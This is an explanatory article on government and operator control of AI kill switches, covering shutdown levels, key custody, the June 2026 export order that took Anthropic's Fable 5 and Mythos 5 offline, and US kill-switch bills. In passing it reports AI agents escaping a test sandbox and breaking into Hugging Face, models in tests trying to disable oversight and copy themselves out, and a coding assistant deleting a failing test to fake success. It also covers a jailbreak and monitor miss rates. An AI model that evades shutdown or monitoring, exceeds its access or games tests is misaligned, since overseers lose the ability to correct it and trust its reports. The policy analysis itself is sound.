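# Government Control of AI Kill Switches: Shutdown Orders, Dual Keys and Custody of Credentials

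## What an AI kill switch is and who can hold it

An AI kill switch is any technical means of rapidly stopping, suspending or restricting a running AI system. The idea comes from industry. Factory machines have emergency stops, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) explains, and refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University, November 2026) describes those plant systems as the closest equivalents to what legislators now want for AI. Interest rose sharply in the summer of 2026, after a US government order in June led the company Anthropic to take two of its models offline. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions) run by its competitor OpenAI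 broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which added to the interest. Much of the dispute since then is about who should be able to stop an AI system: the operator (the company that runs it, usually also its developer), the government, or both together.

Journalists and politicians use the term more loosely. At a summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to halt development of models that passed certain risk thresholds. Fortune (2024) reported the promise as a "so-called kill switch", although it had no legal force and the companies had not defined the thresholds. *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, a September 2026 USA Today article reprinted in the Arizona Daily Star, uses the phrase for guardrails of every kind, including research into how models work. Such promises and research may well make AI safer, but they cannot interrupt a running system.

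### A family of actions

The core of an AI model is its weights, the many numbers set during training that turn an input into an output. Running the model to produce output is called inference. Large models mostly run in data centres, buildings full of networked computers with their own power supply and cooling. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable hardware can run the model, so stopping one copy does not always stop the others.

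The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, lists most of the possible actions. An operator can block one account without affecting other customers, throttle the model by slowing its output or giving it less computing power, or disable one capability, such as code execution. It can also move users back to an earlier version, which keeps the service running while the suspect model is out of use, or stop inference altogether, so that nobody gets any output. Cutting the power to a data centre is blunter still, because it also stops everything else running in the building.

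None of these actions destroys the model. The weights survive on disk, and somebody can load them again.

The right action depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a malicious customer of a commercial model with an agent that has escaped from a closed environment without its operator's knowledge. The operator can shut out the customer by blocking an internet address or an account, but stopping the escaped agent may require several broad measures at once, with more disruption to bystanders. Some commercial products already let users choose how much to shut down. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

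### The levels at which someone can stop a system

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by the level of technology they act on. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", their term for the party that has technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. This party may be someone other than the AI system's developer or owner. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on emergency shutdowns, names most of the parties in the right-hand column below.

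| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who has technical control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Revoke one agent's access | Suspend all agents on a company account | The business that uses the agent; its software vendor |
| Model service | Block an account or end one job | Withdraw the model from everyone | The operator; its cloud provider |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut every connection to a site | Network carriers, internet exchanges, companies that rent out server space |
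| Data centre | Switch off one server | Cut power to the building | The company that runs the data centre; for outside power, the utility and grid operator |
| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Let the licences of many chips lapse | The company that runs the hardware; under some proposals, the chip maker and a regulator |

Shutting down an AI agent is difficult because it has two parts, the model and the harness, which is the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. In a USA Today article carried by the Arizona Daily Star, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model when it loses the first. The agent may therefore carry on with a substitute after an operator withdraws its model, so somebody also has to disable the harness or the accounts it uses. For software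 inside a business, it is often unclear who that is. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* (October 2026) asks whether the kill switch belongs to the vendor or to the customer's chief information officer.

The operator has the firmest control at the model service, because its own servers answer every request. OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, works at this level. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the mechanism. Each research job has an identifier, and whenever the job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that identifier is still authorised. Once someone has ordered the job to stop, the check fails and output ends within 35 seconds. The delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle the volume of checks. If Control Room goes down, the model software refuses all requests, so work stops instead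 of continuing unsupervised. This arrangement is close to a run permit, a signed, expiring authorisation without which a system stops by itself.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research work; the company has separate means of taking down the models it serves to customers. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the program that launched a job may keep running after the stop, but it gets nothing further from the model. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, which has released no independent test results. A switch of this kind also works only on the operator's own systems, so a developer cannot withdraw a copy of the weights running on hardware it does not control.

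Isolating a site from the internet means reaching many private firms, and Colgan and colleagues warn that missing even one connection is a problem. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping a single building could be "trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug. Colgan and colleagues, however, conclude that US authorities could not lawfully cut the power to a runaway system fast enough. I see no contradiction, because Vermeer has in mind a person standing next to the plug, while Colgan and colleagues have in mind an official who must get someone else to pull it, in a building that may have backup power.

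Chip-level switches are mostly proposals. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, outlined an "operating license" for AI chips, which would not run without valid authorisation. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against determined attackers. In a 2025 speech, Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, called for kill switches in the hardware of AI clusters, arguing that safety work in software assumes the hardware will work as intended (reported in TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*).

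### Six functions in one shutdown

Carrying out the stop is only one part of a shutdown. Somebody must detect a problem, somebody must decide to intervene, and somebody must hold the shutdown credential, which is the password, cryptographic key or code that makes a shutdown command valid. After the command is executed, somebody must verify that the system has stopped, and somebody must decide whether it may run again. The power to make that last decision is called restart authority.

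Even inside one company, detecting a problem, deciding to act and carrying out the shutdown can take very different amounts of time. Control Room's 35 seconds cover only execution. In August 2026, OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for the decision. Staff who cannot establish within that time that an alert is false are expected to pause the activity. Detection has no such limit, and a fast switch cannot stop behaviour that nobody has noticed. According to Axios's account of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, automated monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks in ten trials each. It missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Those figures come from one monitoring system and attacks designed to test it, so they do not give a general detection rate.

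An agent can acknowledge an instruction to stop and still have working access to its tools, so shutdown needs a separate test. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are doing nothing. For now, operators often decide for themselves whether to restart. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

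Many different organizations can share these functions. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's security staff notice that an AI agent is copying patient files to an unknown address. They alert a government agency, which decides that the model behind the agent must stop. Two of the operator's officers, who each hold half of the shutdown credential, sign the command together. The cloud company whose servers run the model carries out the command. An outside auditor examines the server records and confirms that the model has produced no output since. Three weeks later, a court rules that the model may run again.

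If the hospital overlooks the copying, or one of the officers cannot be found, the result is a missed shutdown, in which a system that should have stopped keeps running. A wrongful shutdown stops a system that should have kept running. It can happen because the agency makes a mistake or abuses its power, or because a thief steals both halves of the credential and can act without any decision by the agency.

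### Order authority and key custody

The agency in the example has order authority, the legal power to command an operator to shut down a system, but it cannot shut the system down itself. The two officers have key custody, which means they hold a shutdown credential or a share in one. An order legally obliges the operator to shut the system down, but the system keeps running until a keyholder acts. If the operator refuses, the agency must rely on fines and courts. A command with a valid credential stops the system whether or not any law permits it, so officers who lose patience with the agency can stop the model without an order and answer for it afterwards.

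Press coverage often confuses the power to order a shutdown with the ability to carry one out. The Indian Express wrote that the AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security authority "to shut off systems using kill switch mechanisms", but the bill would let the department order a company to act. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* (July 2026) correctly states that officials would get neither a button in a government building nor direct access to developers' servers.

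*Who Can Say No?* (autumn 2026) distinguishes technical control, whether anyone can stop a system, from institutional control, whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should. Institutional control depends on technical control, but the technical means can exist without anyone being in a position to use them. *The Law of Stop* (autumn 2026) similarly argues that legal authority and technical capacity must connect but can rest with different parties. For example, a regulator may order a company to use a control that the law requires the company to maintain.

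*The Law of Stop* also requires the recipient of a stop command to check that it is genuine and that the sender has authority over that particular intervention. Otherwise, anyone who seemed plausible could hijack the system. A government that can order a shutdown but not carry one out itself therefore still needs a secure way to prove that its orders are real. A forged order would have to deceive the operator's staff, who can call the agency to check, whereas a stolen shutdown credential works directly on the machine.

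### Four arrangements

Who can order a shutdown and who holds the keys can vary by level. For example, a government might license the chips while the operator alone controls the model service. For any one switch, there are four main arrangements.

The operator may control the switch alone, as OpenAI does with Control Room. The people deciding know the system and can act without waiting for an agency. But they also bear the commercial cost of stopping it, and outsiders can only ask them to do so. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, describes a developer who spots a serious problem in another company's system and may need hours or days to find the right people there and persuade them to act.

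Under the next arrangement, the government decides on a shutdown and orders it, while the operator keeps the credential and carries out the order. The June 2026 order to Anthropic worked this way. The AI Kill Switch Act would too, with the company confirming the shutdown and the government verifying it. A proposed amendment in the United Kingdom would let ministers order the shutdown of an AI system or of the data centre that runs it, according to a July 2026 law-firm article on Mondaq.

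Joint control divides the credential, or the right to use it, between the operator and the government, perhaps with others. Most of its terms come from nuclear weapons and cryptography. Under a two-person rule, two authorised people must be present or agree before anyone can act on a critical system. A dual key requires action by two separate parties, such as two governments. More generally, a k-of-n rule lets any k of n keyholders trigger the action. If the keyholders are an operator and a regulator, a 2-of-2 rule lets either of them block a shutdown, while a 1-of-2 rule lets either of them impose one, so the term "joint control" is ambiguous without the numbers. Extra keyholders add less protection if one event or shared weakness can make several of them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, two officers might log in through the same compromised system.

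Who can shut a system down also depends on whether the keys permit it to run or command it to stop. A 2024 report on governing computing power, summarised by Slashdot, suggested a chip licence that a regulator would renew periodically and the chip maker would administer. Both would take part in keeping the chip running, but the regulator alone could stop it, or at least slow it down, by not renewing the licence.

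That licence comes close to the remaining arrangement, in which the government holds a credential. The government can then stop the system without the operator's help, even against its will. It might hold the only credential or a duplicate of the operator's. Key escrow is the practice of depositing a copy of a key with a third party, often the state, for later use. ControlAI argues for government switches on grounds of speed, since a regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency might have to stop several companies at once. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argued that putting switches in chips would make customers at home and abroad fear a unilateral shutdown of their computing by the US government. Theft is a separate worry. According to the Slashdot summary, cybercriminals could target the chip licence's remote switch if it were badly built.

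## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By the night of 12 June, no customer could use either version. The government's written order only required Anthropic to keep the models from foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it cut off everyone.

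### Friday 12 June

The events began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies also called between then and Friday morning. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

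Axios and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) both report that Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. Each relies on an unnamed source on Anthropic's side, possibly the same person, and neither cites an official who confirms the figure. In Axios' more detailed version, the government phoned Anthropic at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. Both models were still running at 2:30 pm, when that deadline would have passed, and the letter came almost three hours later. The 90 minutes therefore applied to a spoken demand that Anthropic did not meet, while the written order took effect immediately, without notice.

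The two sides also disagree about what happened before the call. Nolan's source says that nobody had told Anthropic of a national security threat until then, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account of hours of talks that morning. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department to ask when it first raised its concern and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem before the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

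### How an export rule became a shutdown

Export controls limit what a country's companies may send abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of the rules for civilian technology. To restrict one company quickly, the bureau can privately send it an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter binds immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would need, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The bureau had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

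The letter of 12 June required a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The last is known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's own country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt, but Anthropic engineers on temporary work visas are not, so the licence requirement covered some of the company's own staff as well as its customers abroad.

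Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had known which users were American. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order left no time to build one. Many requests also come through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model automatically, so the model's operator may not know who the end user is. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under that threat, Anthropic withdrew the whole model when the order required it to block only some accounts, and American customers lost a service that the letter did not forbid them to use.

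Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, confirms that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited this risk. The regulation is an odd basis for excluding Canadians and Britons, however, because it applies to a short list of countries. Harvard Law Review also notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

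More basically, using a model remotely may not be an export at all. The user sends text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the operator's servers. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export control, a bill that would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had the power.

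The government can argue that ordinary use of a model lets some of its technology leak out through distillation, the practice of asking a model huge numbers of questions and training a rival on the answers. Harvard Law Review replies that the regulations exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, from deemed exports, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government, that some outputs, such as those that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, may themselves be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular outputs.

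An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend legally, but it would have affected only Anthropic's foreign employees and left every customer connected. The actual directive had to rely on the doubtful reading to work as a shutdown. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged that reading in court on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's authority. The department withdrew the directive a week later.

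### How serious was the jailbreak?

The letter cited a legal risk but gave no supporting facts, so the government's case comes mainly from officials' later statements. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Nolan relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used it. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

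In Anthropic's account, the jailbreak was much less serious. Amazon's prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Judging by these results, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

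Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal at stake, so outside opinion matters. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending software ask every day. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, but Luta Security concedes that they had not yet read the report, which weakens the letter as support. The signatures show how much defenders valued the models but don't help establish how dangerous the jailbreak was.

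In July, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that it was based on a phone call and said that the government makes its own assessments of the risks of such models. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI. Anthropic says that the center tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, but together they increase the need for the missing assessment.

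The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic measured what this particular jailbreak had released. An official could accept every one of its results and still worry about the next jailbreak, because Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, and Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Anthropic answers that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and that no company can promise a model without jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, nobody could release anything new. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. This would explain why GPT-5.5 stayed online, although the official did not say where the bar was. Without the government's analysis, outsiders cannot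 tell whether the 12 June shutdown was wrongful.

In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but complained that this order did not meet those standards. Amodei had made a similar proposal in an essay days earlier, which, as Rozenshtein recounts, called for third-party risk assessment and protection against political favouritism. Anthropic had a concrete reason to worry about favouritism, because it was already fighting the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Members of Congress have since introduced bills with their own procedures.

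### The route back

The letter of 12 June was to stay in force until the bureau replaced or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could apply for licences through the usual export portal, but in practice it negotiated the models' return in almost daily meetings in Washington. Officials promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic had addressed the government's security concerns, Fortune (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the talks. In their letter, the House members asked three questions that a published procedure would have answered: what criteria the department would apply, how long the decision would take, and who in the administration would make it.

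Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed barred, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense because a list of approved organisations let Anthropic identify users, which it could not do for the general public.

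Fable returned after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable came back the next day.

According to DW, Lutnick's letter cited three commitments by Anthropic as the grounds for lifting the restrictions. The company would detect and deal with security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The last commitment goes well beyond repairing one jailbreak. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, a standard no engineer could test a model against.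 He also kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. The official who gave the order had also held the authority to let the models restart, on terms that he and the company worked out in private.

### Customers and foreign governments

Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so most customers had a fallback. The interruption was worst for businesses that had built Fable into their own software. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some systems automatically adopt the newest model, so a company could depend on Fable without having chosen it, and could lose service even if all its staff were American. Customers had little prospect of compensation, because Anthropic's standard terms, quoted by Mondaq, let it suspend a service that the law prohibits without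 liability for the consequences.

Fable had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have relied on it heavily. The political reaction was much larger than any documented disruption. Nolan collected responses from Europe, where the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable when it went offline. The episode strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing power under a country's own control. Renting servers at home is not enough to secure that control because, as Mondaq points out, a foreign company can still connect to a model hosted in a British data centre and shut it down.

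Allies had no part in the decision and received no warning, although their citizens made up much of the group named in the order. They also waited longer for Mythos 5, because the partial release on 26 June covered US organisations. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about access for its foreign partners.

### A shutdown without a state-held key

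The government never held a shutdown credential. It had the authority to order a shutdown, and the company's engineers carried it out less than five hours after the letter arrived. The earlier phone call had asked for the same result and achieved nothing, so the letter's legal force, with its penalties, made the difference. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. The case is good evidence that the state does not need a key to stop a commercial model quickly, at least when the operator is a law-abiding company that controls access to the model. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen with an operator that refuses, or with a model whose weights anyone can download.

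The government acted quickly partly because it skipped checks. Kessler told the committee that the decision had gone through no interagency review, and that none was required. By contrast, an ordinary export licence application also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler showed no sign of giving up the method. He said companies now know that the bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignore the voluntary arrangement for sharing new models with the government before release. President Trump had set up that arrangement by executive order on 2 June.

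The order also dealt with misuse by people. Nobody claimed that Fable or Mythos had escaped Anthropic's control or resisted an instruction. Export law would be a poor tool if one of them had, because it governs who may have access to a technology and leaves the technology running. Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have kept both models working inside the company for all 18 days. The public shutdown happened because Anthropic's records didn't show its users' nationality. An operator that could check nationality could comply with the same order by disconnecting only its foreign users. Greenberg Traurig was soon advising companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals, so a future order of this kind may not lead to a shutdown.

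## Bills that require a switch and bills that let government use it

In June, the Commerce Department had to stretch an export rule to get two models taken offline. Six weeks later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would create a dedicated shutdown power. In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they call the June method awkward and promise "clear authority and process" in its place.

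The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a switch and would let the government order them to use it. A legislature could adopt either measure without the other. A Senate bill from September contains only the requirement to keep a switch. California's legislature passed a version of that requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. By November 2026 the same governor was asking for both measures. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

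### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The bill would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002, in the part that governs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. In the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 13 July, an AI system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or an API, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every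 year, without going back to Congress.

A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider the chance that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to adopt a graduated scheme in which the response grows with the risk.

The draft does not require a company to prove in advance that its switch works, and it sets no maximum time for the switch to take effect. CISA would publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary and could appear up to three months after the deadline for the rule that requires the switch. Campaigners have described the bill as stronger than this. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, which gives the bill's number as H.R. 9917, says companies would have to submit their systems for testing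 before deployment, but the July draft has no such requirement.

The government's power to order a shutdown depends on a "covered incident". Four kinds of event qualify:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
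- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws) or "other structured testing".

The Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can block an order. In June, by contrast, the Commerce Department acted without any interagency review. An order under the bill must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so it could be as narrow as suspending one account. The company must then preserve the weights and records, tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm that it has complied.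 CISA checks compliance by audit, remote data or inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress, although the bill sets no deadline.

A company that disagrees has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who gave the order, to reconsider, and it must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the court has no deadline to rule. Only the company can use these routes. A customer sued over the June directive, but under this bill customers would get notice of an order and have no right to challenge it.

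The bill has no procedure for ending an order either. It sets no expiry date and no test that a company must pass before turning the system back on. The Secretary would probably decide when the system could restart until a court intervened, and the company would again have to negotiate for permission.

No clause gives CISA a key, a copy of one, or remote control of the company's servers, so the Secretary could issue orders, but the company would keep the keys.

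### Hard cases

The bill may not cover a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research. The conditions about outside users and revenue both refer to "such technology". If that phrase means the individual model, the bill does not cover this one, because no outsider can use it and it earns nothing. But a company may qualify through its other products, and the bill then requires it to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could include any expensive model it runs. This wider reading fits the bill's purpose better, since an internal model can escape too. However, a company resisting an order could point out that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes the bill as a response to incidents involving a "deployed" model. On either reading, the bill does not cover a laboratory that sells nothing unless the Secretary rewrites the definitions.

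The narrow reading would also exempt new products. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If the revenue condition applies model by model, the act would not have covered Fable 5 until January 2027, regardless of how many people were using it. The Secretary could fix this in the first annual rule, but Congress could fix it more safely by applying the threshold to a company's total AI revenue.

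The testing exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately tempt models to resist shutdown, and companies would have a reason to test less if every instance of resistance counted as an incident. But a test can go wrong. Lieu's office cites the July attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill and says that OpenAI's model "escaped its testing sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI could argue that the whole episode took place during structured testing and was therefore not a covered incident. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent inside another company's servers has left that environment. The government's argument is stronger, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it or requiring it to be controlled. Adding a few words to limit the exclusion to effects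 that stay inside the test environment would settle the matter.

A less obvious problem is that behaviour in a test could not justify an order, even if the model is already in public use. In the press release, Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, one of the bill's supporters, says that advanced models in controlled tests tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. If testers got this result with a model that millions of people were already using, it would be strong evidence about the deployed model, which has the same weights. Officials would still have to wait until the model did the same thing outside a test before they could issue an order.

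The Secretary would not always have to wait for harm. An incident must have "occurred", but three of the four kinds require no injury or damage, so the Secretary could act as soon as a model hid something from its monitors. Acting would be harder when the danger is clear but the model has not yet misbehaved. If intelligence officers learned that a terrorist group planned to use a model in an attack the following week, the Secretary would struggle to find a covered incident. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in the graduated scheme that the Secretary must consider when writing the rule on companies' capabilities, not in the power to issue orders. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the press release that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", which is more than the draft allows.

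For the same reason, the bill might not have authorised the June shutdown that helped to inspire it. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, but nobody had shown that the model was sabotaging a shutdown, hiding anything or causing deaths. A government lawyer might argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but that stretches the definition, and Anthropic would reply that the researchers' work was itself structured testing. The June dispute was about people misusing a model, and the bill is written mainly for systems that go wrong by themselves.

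The trigger is very wide for systems that go wrong by themselves, because the loss-of-control definition sets no minimum severity. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so it can report success has pursued a goal its developer did not intend, and may also have concealed what it did. Read literally, the bill would require the company to report this to the government within 15 days and would allow the Secretary to issue an order. The only safeguard against an excessive order is the requirement that it be proportionate, and the Secretary is the first judge of that. The bill would better match its sponsors' stated aims if it set a severity threshold for loss of control and added a separate power to act on credible risk.

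### What refusal would cost

The Secretary could fine a company up to $20 million for each day that it violated the emergency provisions, and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as having no switch. A company at the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would quickly ruin it. But the maximum is the same for every company, and one with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, enough to cover each day's fine in about three and a half hours.

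Shutting down one model would rarely cost a company all its revenue, since customers can often use an older model, as Anthropic's customers did in June. For a very large operator, though, the fine could still cost less than losing its main product for a month. Setting the fine as a percentage of revenue would avoid this.

The threat of a court order may matter more than fines. The Secretary can refer a violation, even one that is only "about to occur", to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", presumably including an injunction. Executives who defy an injunction risk punishment for contempt. Fines require notice and a hearing, so in the first hours of an emergency they work only as a threat.

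Another clause could weaken the penalties further. A "technical defect" that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. The drafters may have been thinking of paperwork. But if a company received an order and found that its switch did not work, its lawyers would certainly cite this clause, and the company might have a month to repair the switch without penalty.

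### A button for companies only

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, took a narrower approach in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Hill, Kennedy said that companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. Companies would therefore still decide when to shut down a model, and one that delayed because a shutdown was expensive would not be breaking the law.

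On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance the bill. This shortcut avoids the usual debate and votes, but a single senator can stop it, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, did. He argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements on it, and that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into systems that analyse drug prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because another study would mean more delay. Kennedy calls his bill imperfect but necessary in The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

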